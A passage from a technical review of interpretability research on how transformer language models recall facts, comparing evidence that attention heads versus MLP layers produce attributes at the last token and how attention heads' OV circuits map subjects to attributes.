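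Neither result shows that the model handles "the capital of" in an ordinary sentence in the same way. In the closest comparison, *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", as well as from examples. Both kinds of vector worked, but they came mostly from different heads. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Like an instruction, and unlike a list of examples, a factual prompt names its relation in words, so the heads that Todd and colleagues identified may not be the ones that bring the relation to the last token in factual recall.

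### Reading the relation with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal vectors. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes to predict the relation between two entities from the outputs of attention heads in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, three Llama and one Qwen. They showed each model a sentence with both entities blanked out, had it complete the text, and took the head outputs just before it produced the second entity. In their main test, the first entity was always the subject and the second the attribute. The probe chose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

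| What the probe receives | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Each head's whole output | 90–91% |
| Only what each head reads from the last token of the subject | about 65% |
| Combined output of the attention layer | 75–87% |

The drop from about 90% to 65% suggests that much of the relation information comes from tokens other than the subject's last one. But 65% is still far above chance. Some relations are more likely than others if the subject is a bridge, and the relation may also affect how strongly the heads attend to the subject.

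The probe could be succeeding partly by recognising words typical of each relation. To check this, Popovič and Färber compared the tokens that contributed most to its decisions with each relation's most characteristic words. The rank correlation was only about 0.1, and only 5% to 8% of the errors were consistent with a strong reliance on such words. However, nearly half of the evidence for the chosen relation came from tokens at least somewhat characteristic of it.

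Like the logit lens, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe learns whichever differences separate the examples, and later layers may ignore those differences. Popovič and Färber point out that their analysis explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as Wang and colleagues' transplants, which change the answer. Popovič and Färber's probe also draws on heads from many layers, so its accuracy does not show that the relation was present before the last token read the subject.

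### A relation, a format or an answer type?

Prompt format accounts for a large part of some function vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and categories, from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In one example with Llama 3.1 70B, the antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket, the start of an answer such as "(a)", by 53 points.

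The same models also have heads whose outputs depend mainly on the relation and much less on the format. Opiełka and colleagues combined these outputs into "concept vectors". In the "salty" example, the concept vector raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format it came from. But these heads were almost entirely different from the ones with the strongest causal effect, and concept vectors did almost nothing unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. The models therefore represent the relation in a fairly general form, but the heads that do most to start the task produce outputs tied to the format.

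Other experiments show that what the last token carries can work across formats. Variengien and Winsor moved the last token's whole vector from prompts that put the question before the story to prompts that put the question after the story, and the model still answered the question from the original prompt. However, the whole vector can contain much more than the sum of a few heads' outputs, and reordering the question and story is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice.

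Fierro and colleagues separated the relation in factual prompts from the language of the answer. They took the last token's vector from an English prompt, such as "France's capital is", and put it into a prompt in another language that asked for a different attribute of the same subject, such as the official language of France in Spanish. With vectors from the middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often gave the capital in Spanish, "París", so the vector carried the relation but did not set the language of the answer. With vectors from somewhat later layers, a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany could produce the English "Berlin". Those vectors also determined the language of the answer, but not yet the answer itself. In these two models, the relation therefore reaches the last token before the output language does. The Spanish answers also show that the middle-layer vector does more than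 favour a list of English city names.

It could still represent an answer type that does not depend on language, such as "a city". Todd and colleagues tested a related idea by building new vectors that matched a function vector only in the 100 words it favoured most. If favouring suitable answers were all that mattered, the new vectors should have worked as well as the originals. Accuracy in GPT-J, on prompts without examples, was:

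| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% |

For antonyms and capitalisation, the favoured words explain almost none of the effect. For capitals, the only factual relation in the table, they may explain much of it, but that result varied widely between runs. Hendel and colleagues have clearer evidence from a simple list task. They gave the model examples in which the answer was the last item of a list, then inserted a vector for choosing the first item. The model chose the first item 78% of the time. Both tasks have the same possible answers, so a vector that carried only the answer type could not have caused the switch.

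None of Wang and colleagues' ten relations allows the same comparison for facts, because no two of them share both a kind of subject and a kind of attribute. Only one relation has cities as its attributes, so a vector that encoded only "answer with a city" could be enough to produce "Berlin" from a prompt about Germany. Popovič and Färber's results are open to a similar reading. Their probe in Llama-3.1-8B, which classified prompts into 16 relations, identified "constellation", which has few possible attributes, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99%. The score was 40% for "part of", whose attribute can be nearly anything. A better test would transplant vectors between prompts about a person's place of birth and place of death, because both answers are places and only the relation distinguishes them.

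## Do attention heads or MLP layers produce the attribute at the last token?

Once the last token carries the relation, either an attention head or an MLP layer could produce the attribute there. An attention head could attend to "Colosseum" and write "Italy" directly. Or the head could copy over a representation of "Colosseum", which an MLP layer at the last token would then turn into "Italy".

In principle, either attention heads or an MLP layer can produce the attribute. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves this for an idealised model in which each subject's vector has a separate block of numbers encoding the attribute for each relation. In one construction, which needs no MLP layer, each relation has its own head. That head attends to the subject only when the prompt names its relation, and then copies out the matching block. In the other construction, attention gives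 every position equal weight, and an MLP picks out the right block. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which construction a trained model resembles.

### Counting extraction events

Geva and colleagues approached it by applying the logit lens to each layer's update instead of to the whole residual stream. They took the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the last token, a_N^l, and compared two words:

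t′ = the word with the highest score in a_N^l W_U

t* = the word the model finally predicts

If the two match, they call it an extraction event. The extraction rate is the share of queries with an event in at least one layer. They ran the same test on the MLP outputs, m_N^l. The test is demanding because a single layer's update has to rank "Italy" above about 50,000 other vocabulary items without the rest of the residual stream.

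| Updates tested | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, when the last token cannot read the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, when the last token cannot read non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP layers | 31.3% | 41.0% |

In GPT-2 XL, attention produced an event in an average of 2.15 layers per query, compared with 0.38 for the MLP layers. The attention events cluster in the upper layers where blocking attention to the subject harms the prediction most, which suggests that this attention often carries the attribute itself.

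The non-subject positions in this experiment include the last token's own position. When the last token of GPT-2 XL could attend only to itself and the subject's last token, the extraction rate was 44.4%, about two thirds of normal. When it could attend only to the subject's last token, the rate was 23.5%. So extraction draws on both the subject and what the last token already holds, as expected if the last token's vector works as a query. Part of each drop may have another cause, since many of these interventions also blocked attention to the first word of the prompt, which the model needs whatever that word is. About 30% of queries still show an extraction event when the last token cannot attend to the subject. In those cases, the attribute may have arrived through other words, or the heads may favour a likely answer of the right type.

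Some queries count toward both rates. Geva and colleagues report that an attention event preceded the MLP event in 17.4% of examples, and that only the MLP layers produced an event in another 10.2%. If both figures are shares of all queries, they nearly add up to the MLP rate of 31.3%. On that reading, more than half of the MLP events repeat what attention had already written, and attention or MLP layers produced an event in about 78% of queries. The model also answered the remaining fifth correctly, although no single layer's update had the answer as its top word.

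### Two controls

If "Italy" were already the top word in the vector at "Colosseum", an attention head would only have to pass that vector on. To test for this, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to find the attribute's rank in the subject's vector for every attention event. The average rank was 999.5, so the attention output had lifted the attribute past many other candidates.

This rules out only the simplest kind of copying. Rank 1,000 is within the top 2% of the vocabulary, so enrichment had already moved the attribute much of the way up the ranking. A head could also pick up a component that represents "Italy" even if the word doesn't rank high at the subject's position, because the logit lens can miss information.

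The second control tests whether the heads need the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues saved the vectors at the subject's tokens from an early point in the network (the raw token vectors, or those after layer 1, 5, 10 or 20) and fed them to the attention heads in all later layers. In GPT-2 XL this lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the non-subject positions had a weaker effect. The rate was 5% when those positions used raw token vectors, but 59% when they used vectors from after the first layer. The heads can therefore use the relation's words after very little processing, while the subject needs many layers. A separate gradient-based analysis is consistent with this. It found that the subject's tokens keep influencing the answer until about two thirds of the way through the network, while the other words influence it mostly in the first few layers.

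Heads still sometimes extracted the attribute from early subject vectors, in which the name has barely been processed. This would be possible if the heads' own weights link names to attributes.

### MLP layers that turn a country into its capital

A month later, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) described a process in which the heads do much less. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, they applied the logit lens to the last token's residual stream in GPT-J, BLOOM (an open model with 176 billion parameters) and four sizes of GPT-2. The models' three main tasks were to name a capital, capitalise the name of a colour and put a verb into the past tense. Each prompt contained one worked example, such as the capital of France, before the question.

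When Merullo and colleagues asked the 24-layer GPT-2 medium for the capital of Poland, the top word at the last token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward. In layer 19, the attention update left "Poland" on top, and the MLP update then replaced it with "Warsaw". They compare this to a program that first fetches a function's argument and then applies the function. They saw the same crossover in most of their combinations of model and task, typically about two thirds of the way through the network.

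They then took o_city, the vector that the layer-19 MLP had added for Poland, and used it in a prompt unrelated to capitals. The prompt repeats "table mug free China" so that the model predicts "China" next. When they replaced the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with o_city, "Beijing" became the top word. Across all countries, the capital's average rank improved from about 10th to about 3rd, and it became the top word in 21.3% of cases. The corresponding vectors made the right word the top word in 53.5% of cases for capitalisation and 7.8% for the past tense. For capitals, the most common failure, in about 37% of cases, was that the output barely changed. In GPT-J, the vector for capitalisation also worked well, but the one for capitals had a very weak effect.

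Since one fixed vector serves for both Poland and China, it can't contain the name of a capital. It has to work as an offset:

vector for "Poland" + o_city ≈ vector for "Warsaw"

vector for "China" + o_city ≈ vector for "Beijing"

Researchers had found such regularities in word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word one fixed vector. They break down when many subjects share an attribute. If adding the same offset to "Argentina" and to "Mexico" gave exactly the vector for "Spanish", the two countries would need the same vector. Merullo and colleagues found a matching limit in GPT-2 medium. When the relation was not one-to-one, as with nationalities, official languages and kinds of animal, the subject hardly ever rose towards the top at the last token. The model still gave the right nationality 73% of the time and the right language 71% of the time, so it must have reached those answers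 another way.

They also removed whole MLP layers, starting from the top of the network. Removing 24 layers from BLOOM cut accuracy on the colour task by 73 percentage points, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the answer, but by only 17 points when the prompt already contained the answer in the required form. This shows that the upper MLP layers matter for producing words that the prompt does not contain. It is weak evidence about facts, because capitalising "brown" involves little factual recall, and about the last token, because the removal affects every position.

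### From heads that pass the subject to an MLP that changes the answer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the components that carry out these two steps. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings to make prompts without worked examples, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Most of their detailed results come from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They repeated the main experiments on larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and two versions of Llama-2-7B, and added a second task about which company developed a product.

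In GPT-2 small, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had the largest direct effects on the capital's score. Both attend mainly to the country. The more strongly they attend to it, the further their output points in the direction of the country's name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. This suggests that the heads carry the subject to the last token.

The layer-9 head fits both accounts because it passes on the country and also writes some of the answer. When Lv and colleagues put the country's vector through the head's OV circuit and applied the unembedding, correct capitals appeared among the top five words, even when they used the country's raw token vector. They call this "partial function application". In the task about products and their developers, the layer-9 head was inactive, while the layer-10 head remained active.

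The country was still more probable than the capital after the attention update in layer 10. The MLP update in that layer reversed the order. Yet when Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to that update alone, both words had a probability of about zero. To see how such a vector could change the ranking, they approximated the MLP output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant vector b:

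m ≈ b + Σ_h w_h · (output of head h) + w_r · x

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, and the weights and b are the same for all countries. When projected onto the plane spanned by the unembedding vectors of the country and its capital, b pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. The constant b thus plays much the same role as o_city does for Merullo and colleagues.

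The 0.946 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plane has only two dimensions and a vector with a random direction would reach that value about one time in ten. The whole MLP output reached only 0.361, compared with 0.946 for the constant b. Every prompt also asked for a capital, so b could absorb anything the prompts had in common. Similar values in other models (0.821 in a layer of GPT-2 large, 0.88 and 0.77 in two layers of Llama-2-7B) make chance a poor explanation overall, though Lv and colleagues chose the layers partly by how well they aligned. OPT-1.3B was an exception: for the capital of England, an MLP layer pointed from "England" towards "not", as in "the capital of England is not", with a similarity of 0.778, against 0.1 for the direction towards "London". The reversal itself is stronger evidence, which Lv and colleagues observed directly before and after the MLP update.

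### How far do the accounts conflict?

The layer-10 MLP in GPT-2 small would not count as an extraction event because "Paris" is far from the top of its output, yet it determines whether the model ranks "Paris" or "France" higher. The MLP rates of 31% and 41% therefore likely understate what MLP layers do at the last token. Attention can also contribute to the answer without an event. A fifth of GPT-2 XL's correct answers show no event, which suggests that such partial contributions are common.

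The criterion can also give attention too much credit. The last token can attend to itself, so a late attention event may only repeat what an earlier MLP layer wrote there. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the last token from attending to itself lowered the attention rate from 68.2% to 39.4%. Some of that drop probably comes from removing the relation, but some of the lost events may have been repeats.

Worked examples in the prompt explain little of the disagreement. Lv and colleagues found largely the same important heads whether the prompt had zero, one or two examples. Merullo and colleagues also saw "Poland" become the top word late in the network when they gave no example, although GPT-2 medium then started a full sentence with "The". The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. In GPT-2 small, the country's probability at layer 9 could reach 50% after "the capital of France is" but only about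 5% after "France's capital is", where the top word was usually "located". The same heads were involved in both cases, so the subject's probability at the last token is a poor guide to whether the heads have moved it there.

The choice of relation probably explains more. Capitals are one-to-one, while Geva and colleagues used a broad collection of facts in which many subjects share a language, a sport or an owner. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when enrichment has not been possible, heads copy the plain subject and the model has to apply the function afterwards. Their limit to one-to-one relations doesn't settle the matter, because Lv and colleagues also found the subject passed to the last token when the task was to name a product's developer, and one company can develop many products. But their test set pairs each of its 14 products with a different company, so it could not show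 whether the mechanism works for shared attributes.

These results are compatible with a model that uses both attention heads and MLP layers to produce the attribute for the same fact. The accounts conflict directly only where one includes the claim that heads alone or MLP layers alone produce the attribute, and neither group's experiments support that claim.

### Later comparisons

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, compared attention and MLP layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They asked the models for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the correct lists. They measured how much each update raised or lowered the logits of the subject and of the answers, which captures partial contributions that checking only the top word would miss.

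In the middle layers, attention mostly raised the logit of the subject's own name. It raised the answers' logits slightly around layer 25, while the MLP layers raised them much more, from the middle of the network onward. To test whether the MLP layers depended on the subject, Yan and Jia compared MLP outputs when the last token could attend to the subject and when it was blocked from doing so. The MLP layers gave the answers higher logits when the last token could attend to the subject. This supports the argument-passing account in larger and newer models, and for relations that are not one-to-one. An MLP layer is nonlinear and can write a different vector for each artist, not just a fixed offset.

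The contrast was weaker for cities, where attention promoted the answers more clearly than it did for songs or films. Yan and Jia therefore saw attention contribute most in geography, the subject of Merullo and colleagues' best factual example of MLP computation. Yan and Jia also point out that their method cannot distinguish a layer that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already present. If attention carries a weak signal for a song title from the artist's enriched representation and an MLP layer strengthens it, the MLP layer will show the larger logit even though the recall happened earlier.

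Results from Llama-3.2-3B look more like the account of Geva and colleagues. In a prompt such as "The official religion in Thailand is", if heads delivered only the subject, "Thailand" should become the top word at the last token before the answer does. Lu and colleagues instead tracked the relation word. At layer 16, "religion" or its equivalent was the top word in 43% of English prompts, and the answer replaced it by about layer 21. They also repeated the extraction test but counted only the first layer with an extraction event, so that later repetitions would not inflate the totals. For English prompts, the count was notably high for attention in layer 15.

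The result can depend on the language of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues ran the extraction test on two multilingual models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion). In English, attention produced most of the extraction events, as in GPT-2 XL. In most other languages, MLP layers often produced the answer with no earlier attention event. A third model, mT5-xl, processes the prompt in a separate encoder, and most of its events came from the attention that reads from that encoder.

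Translation may account for part of this difference. For non-English prompts, Lu and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B often represents the answer in English at the last token before converting it to the prompt's language in layers 22 to 27. When they restored single components in layers 22 to 25 of a corrupted run, MLP layers recovered an average of 9.8% of the lost probability, and attention recovered 2.7%. If XGLM and EuroLLM work similarly, an attention head that writes "Buddhism" for a Spanish prompt about Thailand would not count as an extraction event, because the final answer is "budismo". The MLP layer that translates the word would be counted instead, even though it did not retrieve the fact.

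Translation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because MLP outputs also have a strong late effect in English. In a causal-tracing experiment, Fierro and colleagues added noise to the subject, then restored the late outputs at the last token. Both MLP and attention outputs had strong effects, at roughly the same layers in every language they analysed. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues had found such a late effect mainly for attention.

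## How does a single attention head turn an entity into its attribute?

When an attention head writes the attribute at the last token, its OV circuit, the matrix W_VO = W_V W_O, maps the subject to the attribute. W_VO is the same for every prompt, so several groups have tried to work out from the weights alone which facts a head can produce.

### What a head can read and write

Because each head in GPT-2 XL has a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, W_VO has a rank of at most 64. A standard factorisation called the singular value decomposition shows what this means for the subject's vector x:

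x W_VO = Σ_i σ_i (x · r_i) w_i

The sum has at most 64 terms. In each term, r_i is a direction the head reads, w_i is a direction it writes, and σ_i is the gain between the two. The dot product x · r_i measures how much of the reading direction x contains. Any part of x at right angles to all the reading directions has no effect on the output. The writing directions can be quite different from the reading directions, so the head's output can represent something different from its input.

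Suppose the vector at "Colosseum" has a strength of 3 in a direction for Italy, 0 in one for France and 2 in one for stone, and that these directions are at right angles. A country-reading head reads the Italy and France directions but not the stone one, and it writes each country's strength, with a gain of 1, to the direction that raises the score of that country's name. If the last token attends to "Colosseum" with a weight of 0.6, the head adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to Italy and nothing to France or stone. It would add nothing to stone even with an attention weight of 1, so a question about the building's material would need a different head.

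Chughtai and colleagues use this bottleneck to explain why heads specialise. In Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, they found that a head tends to handle one category of attributes, which doesn't always correspond to one relation. For example, head 2 in layer 17 promotes countries along with related cities and currencies.

A head can also do several unrelated jobs. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that individual singular directions within one head have separate functions, with one responding to prominent entities and another to the start of a sequence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the unembedding to the singular vectors of heads that support factual answers in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, to see which words these directions favour. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of r_i and w_i together leaves the matrix unchanged, so *Rethinking Contextualization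 by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) interprets the positive and negative directions separately. A list of the words a head can write does not show which subject leads to which word; finding that requires following an input through the whole matrix.

### Reading facts off the weights

Geva and colleagues did this for every word in the vocabulary at once. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary item holding that token's initial vector. For each head they computed

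G = E^T W_VO E

The row of G for a token contains a score for how strongly the head would promote each word in the vocabulary if it read the token's raw vector. (E also serves as the unembedding here, as in GPT-2.) For each extraction event, meaning a layer whose attention output has the predicted attribute as its top word, they checked whether any head had the attribute among its ten highest-scoring words for any of the subject's tokens. They found a matching head for 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, the matches were spread over about 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

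These rates are probably far above chance. Each extraction event belongs to one layer, and each layer of GPT-2 XL has 25 heads. If the search covers only those heads, random top-ten lists would produce a match in about 1.5% of events for a three-token subject. Real lists are not random, though, and a head that promotes a few common countries for almost any input would match fairly often without encoding anything about the subject.

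The published examples vary in how much knowledge they involve. For the baseball pitcher Barry Zito, one head maps the name fragment "ito" to "Baseball", "MLB", "pitching" and "pitcher". Another maps "iPod" to "Apple". For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, a third head maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". That link applies to Dutch surnames in general, so the head would produce the same output for anyone else with "van" in their name. Saynova and colleagues would count a prediction based on this association as a shortcut.

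Geva and colleagues also looked at the seven heads in GPT-2 XL that extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the queries. They call these heads "knowledge hubs", because their strongest mappings cover hundreds of associations. One head links "Helsinki" to "Finnish", "Blackhawks" to "Chicago" and "Auckland" to "NZ". Another links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish". Many of the pairs also occur in reverse, such as "Chicago" to "Illinois" and "Illinois" to "Chicago", and a few are wrong, such as "Vietnamese" to "Thai". So at least some of what these heads encode is general relatedness between words, which can still produce the right answer when the related word happens to be the correct attribute.

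### Why raw token vectors are a poor stand-in

In a running model, a head in layer 33 reads a token's raw vector plus the outputs that 32 earlier layers have added to it. The raw vector for "ito" is the same in "Zito" as in any other name that contains that token.

Raw vectors also contain few attributes. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the raw vector of each token in a subject and measured the share of subject-related words among the top 50. The highest share for any of a subject's tokens averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J, compared with nearly 50% for the enriched vector in the upper layers.

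A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a head could not produce the attribute. The head may respond to information found only in the enriched vector, or it may be unable to extract the attribute from the subject in its raw form. A match is stronger evidence because it shows that the embedding and the head together are enough to link the two words. But it does not show that this link produced the answer in a particular prompt, since the head may have attended elsewhere.

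### Using a head as a probe

Chughtai and colleagues avoid the problem by using real subject vectors. They run the model on a prompt, take the vector at the subject's last token as the head receives it, and compute

scores = x_subject W_VO W_U

where W_U is the unembedding. This is the head's direct logit attribution with the attention weight set to 1. For a single word such as "Italy", the product W_VO W_U[Italy] is one fixed vector, and its dot product with the subject's vector gives the score. It has the same form as a linear probe, except that nobody has to train it. (Earlier work had shown that a linear map fitted to a relation can often decode the attribute from the subject's vector, and Chughtai and colleagues regard these heads as such maps occurring naturally in the model.)

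They chose heads that draw the answer mainly from the subject, and kept only words to which the probe gave more than 1% probability. Some of the results for Pythia-2.8B were:

| Subject | Layer 17, head 2 | Layer 16, head 12 | Layer 17, head 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum | Italy, Rome | Italy, Rome, Milan | Italy, Rome |
| The Taj Mahal | India | nothing | India, Pakistani |
| Roger Federer | Switzerland | Swiss | nothing |
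| Michael Jordan | USA, Chicago | nothing | Jordan, Nile |
| Niels Bohr | nothing | Swedish, Danish | nothing |

The same head gives sensible countries for both buildings and people with the same weights. For Michael Jordan, one head wrongly promotes the country of Jordan, apparently because the vector still reflects the surname. For Niels Bohr, who was Danish, another promotes "Swedish" as well as "Danish". Heads from other categories stay within their category where possible; for example, a sports head applied to the Colosseum yields "fight".

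Setting the attention weight to 1 is reasonable for heads that attend to the subject regardless of the relation, but less reasonable for a head that usually ignores the subject. The comparison is also qualitative and covers only a few famous subjects.

### A survey of six models

The weight-only test covers far more heads, because it needs no prompts. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned it into a systematic method called MAPS. They replaced the second E with the unembedding, which matters in models where the two matrices differ:

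M = E^T W_VO W_U

They then collected word pairs for 20 relations. Five concern knowledge: a country's capital, a country's language, the company behind a product, the place where someone in an occupation works, and the class to which a thing belongs. The others include past tenses, first letters and translations into French and Spanish. A head's score for a relation is

score = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the top k words in row s of M

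with k = 10 for most relations, or 25 in Llama 3.1 because of its larger vocabulary. If the score reached 15%, they counted the head as implementing the relation. As a control they replaced the heads with random matrices that had the same average and spread of values. No random matrix passed in five of the six models, and five did in GPT-2 XL, compared with 250 real heads.

Elhelo and Geva found heads that map countries to their capitals in every model: 60 in GPT-2 XL, 31 in Pythia-12B, 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 26 in Llama-3.1-70B. The best head in Pythia-12B had the right capital in its top ten for 97% of the countries, and the best in Llama-3.1-70B had it in its top 25 for 87%. The link between products and companies was much weaker, with no head scoring above 18% in Llama-3.1-8B or 36% in Llama-3.1-70B.

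Many heads implemented several relations, and some lowered the score of the right answer instead of raising it. In GPT-2 XL, 19 heads did this for countries' capitals. In the Llama 3.1 models, neighbouring heads often implemented the same relations. This fits the models' design, in which groups of heads share one value matrix and so read the same part of the subject's vector.

Nearly all the heads that the method could classify are in the middle and upper layers. Early heads may do work that single words cannot describe. For example, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a layer-1 head where the components that best match what the head reads respond mostly to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words.

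Elhelo and Geva checked the scores by running models on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They took each head's output at the country's name and counted how often it promoted the right word. For capitals, the correlation with the weight-only score was 0.89 in Pythia-12B and 0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B. For products, it was only 0.49 in Llama-3.1-8B, where hardly any head implements the relation. The scores come from single-token words, but they also predicted what heads do with multi-token names. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation for these names was at most 0.05 below the single-token figure. Raw token vectors may represent countries and other common words better than they represent the people and buildings in most factual prompts.

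The causal test was to set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads at the last token to zero. Elhelo and Geva compared this with removing the same number of random heads, and checked whether the model could still do tasks that involve other relations. In Pythia-12B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Relation | Intact | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before and after removing the relation's heads |
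|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89%, 89% |
| Thing to its class | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90%, 87% |

The damage was specific to the relation. In the Llama 3.1 models the drops were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they exceeded the drops in both comparisons. The test shows that a ranking computed from weights can identify heads the model needs for a given kind of fact. It does not show that a few heads are responsible, because the procedure could remove up to 150 heads, or 250 in the largest model, including many below the 15% threshold.

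### Does the head store the fact or translate it?

Geva and colleagues take the matches they found from the weights alone as evidence that attention heads store facts, whereas Chughtai and colleagues describe the heads that read from the subject as copying attributes from the enriched vector into output directions.

The two descriptions differ in which part of the subject's vector produces the answer. Suppose the Colosseum's vector is the sum of a part that identifies the Colosseum and a part that it shares with other things in Italy. The head's score for "Italy" is then also a sum:

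score = x_identity W_VO W_U[Italy] + x_shared W_VO W_U[Italy]

If the first term supplies most of the score, the head stores the fact and must have a separate association for the Colosseum, the Pantheon and every other subject it handles. If the second term supplies most of it, the vector already represents the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, in a form the unembedding may not reveal, and the head converts this into the word "Italy". The head then needs only one association for all Italian subjects, and the knowledge about the Colosseum is stored in whichever components wrote the shared part of the vector. The MLP layers are the obvious candidates. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes earlier probing and editing studies as strong evidence that they are a place where models store facts.

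A head could store facts in principle. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse a matrix built by adding up one term per fact. With the vectors written as rows, it is

W = Σ_s e_s^T u_a(s)

where e_s is the subject's vector and u_a(s) is the output vector of its attribute. Multiplying the vector of a subject t by this matrix gives

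e_t W = Σ_s (e_t · e_s) u_a(s)

If the subject vectors have length 1 and point in random directions, e_t · e_t is 1 and the other dot products are close to 0. The result is the output vector of t's attribute plus some noise from the other facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that a matrix of rank m acting on vectors of length d can store a number of associations proportional to m × d, apart from logarithmic factors. For a head in GPT-2 XL, m × d is about 100,000, though the theorem does not determine how many facts the head could store in practice. The theorem also assumes that every subject has a different attribute. When many subjects share an attribute, as when many athletes play the same sport, the capacity can be much lower.

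Nichani and colleagues also trained small one-layer transformers on invented facts. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, a model could trade MLP parameters for attention parameters, or the reverse, and still answer almost perfectly, as long as attention had enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation. So training can store facts in attention weights when those weights have enough capacity. They leave open the extent to which larger models do this.

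*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) trains single attention layers without an MLP on small random databases of up to 200 facts. Nothing processes the subject before it reaches these layers, so they have no enriched vector to translate. Shifting dimensions from the query and key matrices to the value and output matrices raised accuracy without adding parameters, which suggests that the OV circuit stores most of the information.

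Even then, a stored fact may have no location of its own. Wong constructs a head that handles where three people were born and where they live. It attends equally to the person and the relation, and its OV circuit, combined with the embedding and unembedding, has these entries:

| Token | Score for Malaysia | Score for Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
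| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

For "Astrid born in", the head adds half of each row and gets 0 for Malaysia and 1 for Singapore. For "Astrid lives in", it gets 1 for Malaysia and 0 for Singapore. Both answers are right, even though Astrid's row is empty and no matrix entry links her to Singapore. Her facts match the default for each relation, while Bernard's and Colin's rows are large enough to override the defaults when necessary.

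In a trained language model, two interventions on the subject's vector would help show whether a head stores the fact or translates a component already in the vector. The first estimates the shared Italian component from other subjects and subtracts it from the Colosseum's vector. A head that translates should then stop promoting "Italy", while a head that stores the fact should continue. The second adds the component to the vector of an invented landmark. A head that translates should then write "Italy", but a head that stores facts should not, because it has no association for that landmark. Both tests need a good estimate of the component, because a trained probe may find a direction that the head does not read. Comparing subjects along the directions the head reads would reduce that risk.

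In the closest existing experiment, Geva and colleagues gave the upper heads subject vectors from early layers. Extraction fell by up to half in GPT-2 XL, so many extractions depend on what later enrichment adds. This is expected if the head translates, but a head that stores the fact could also fail if it recognises the Colosseum only after earlier layers have combined the tokens of the name.

The embedding matrix is also trained, so the vector for "iPod" may already have an Apple component that the head merely translates. The weight-only matches therefore don't establish that the head stores the association, even though they appear without any enrichment. For the MAPS scores, part of an association could also come from the first MLP layer, because Elhelo and Geva passed the token vectors through that layer before applying the heads in every model except Llama-3.1-70B. They omitted this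 step for Llama-3.1-70B, where the results were better without it, so its best capital head, with a score of 87%, is the clearest case of a link that needs only the embedding and the head.

A high score could come from memorisation alone. The test for capitals in Pythia-12B used 32 countries, and each head has 128 dimensions. A matrix of rank 128 can map 32 linearly independent vectors to any 32 outputs, even if the pairs have nothing in common.

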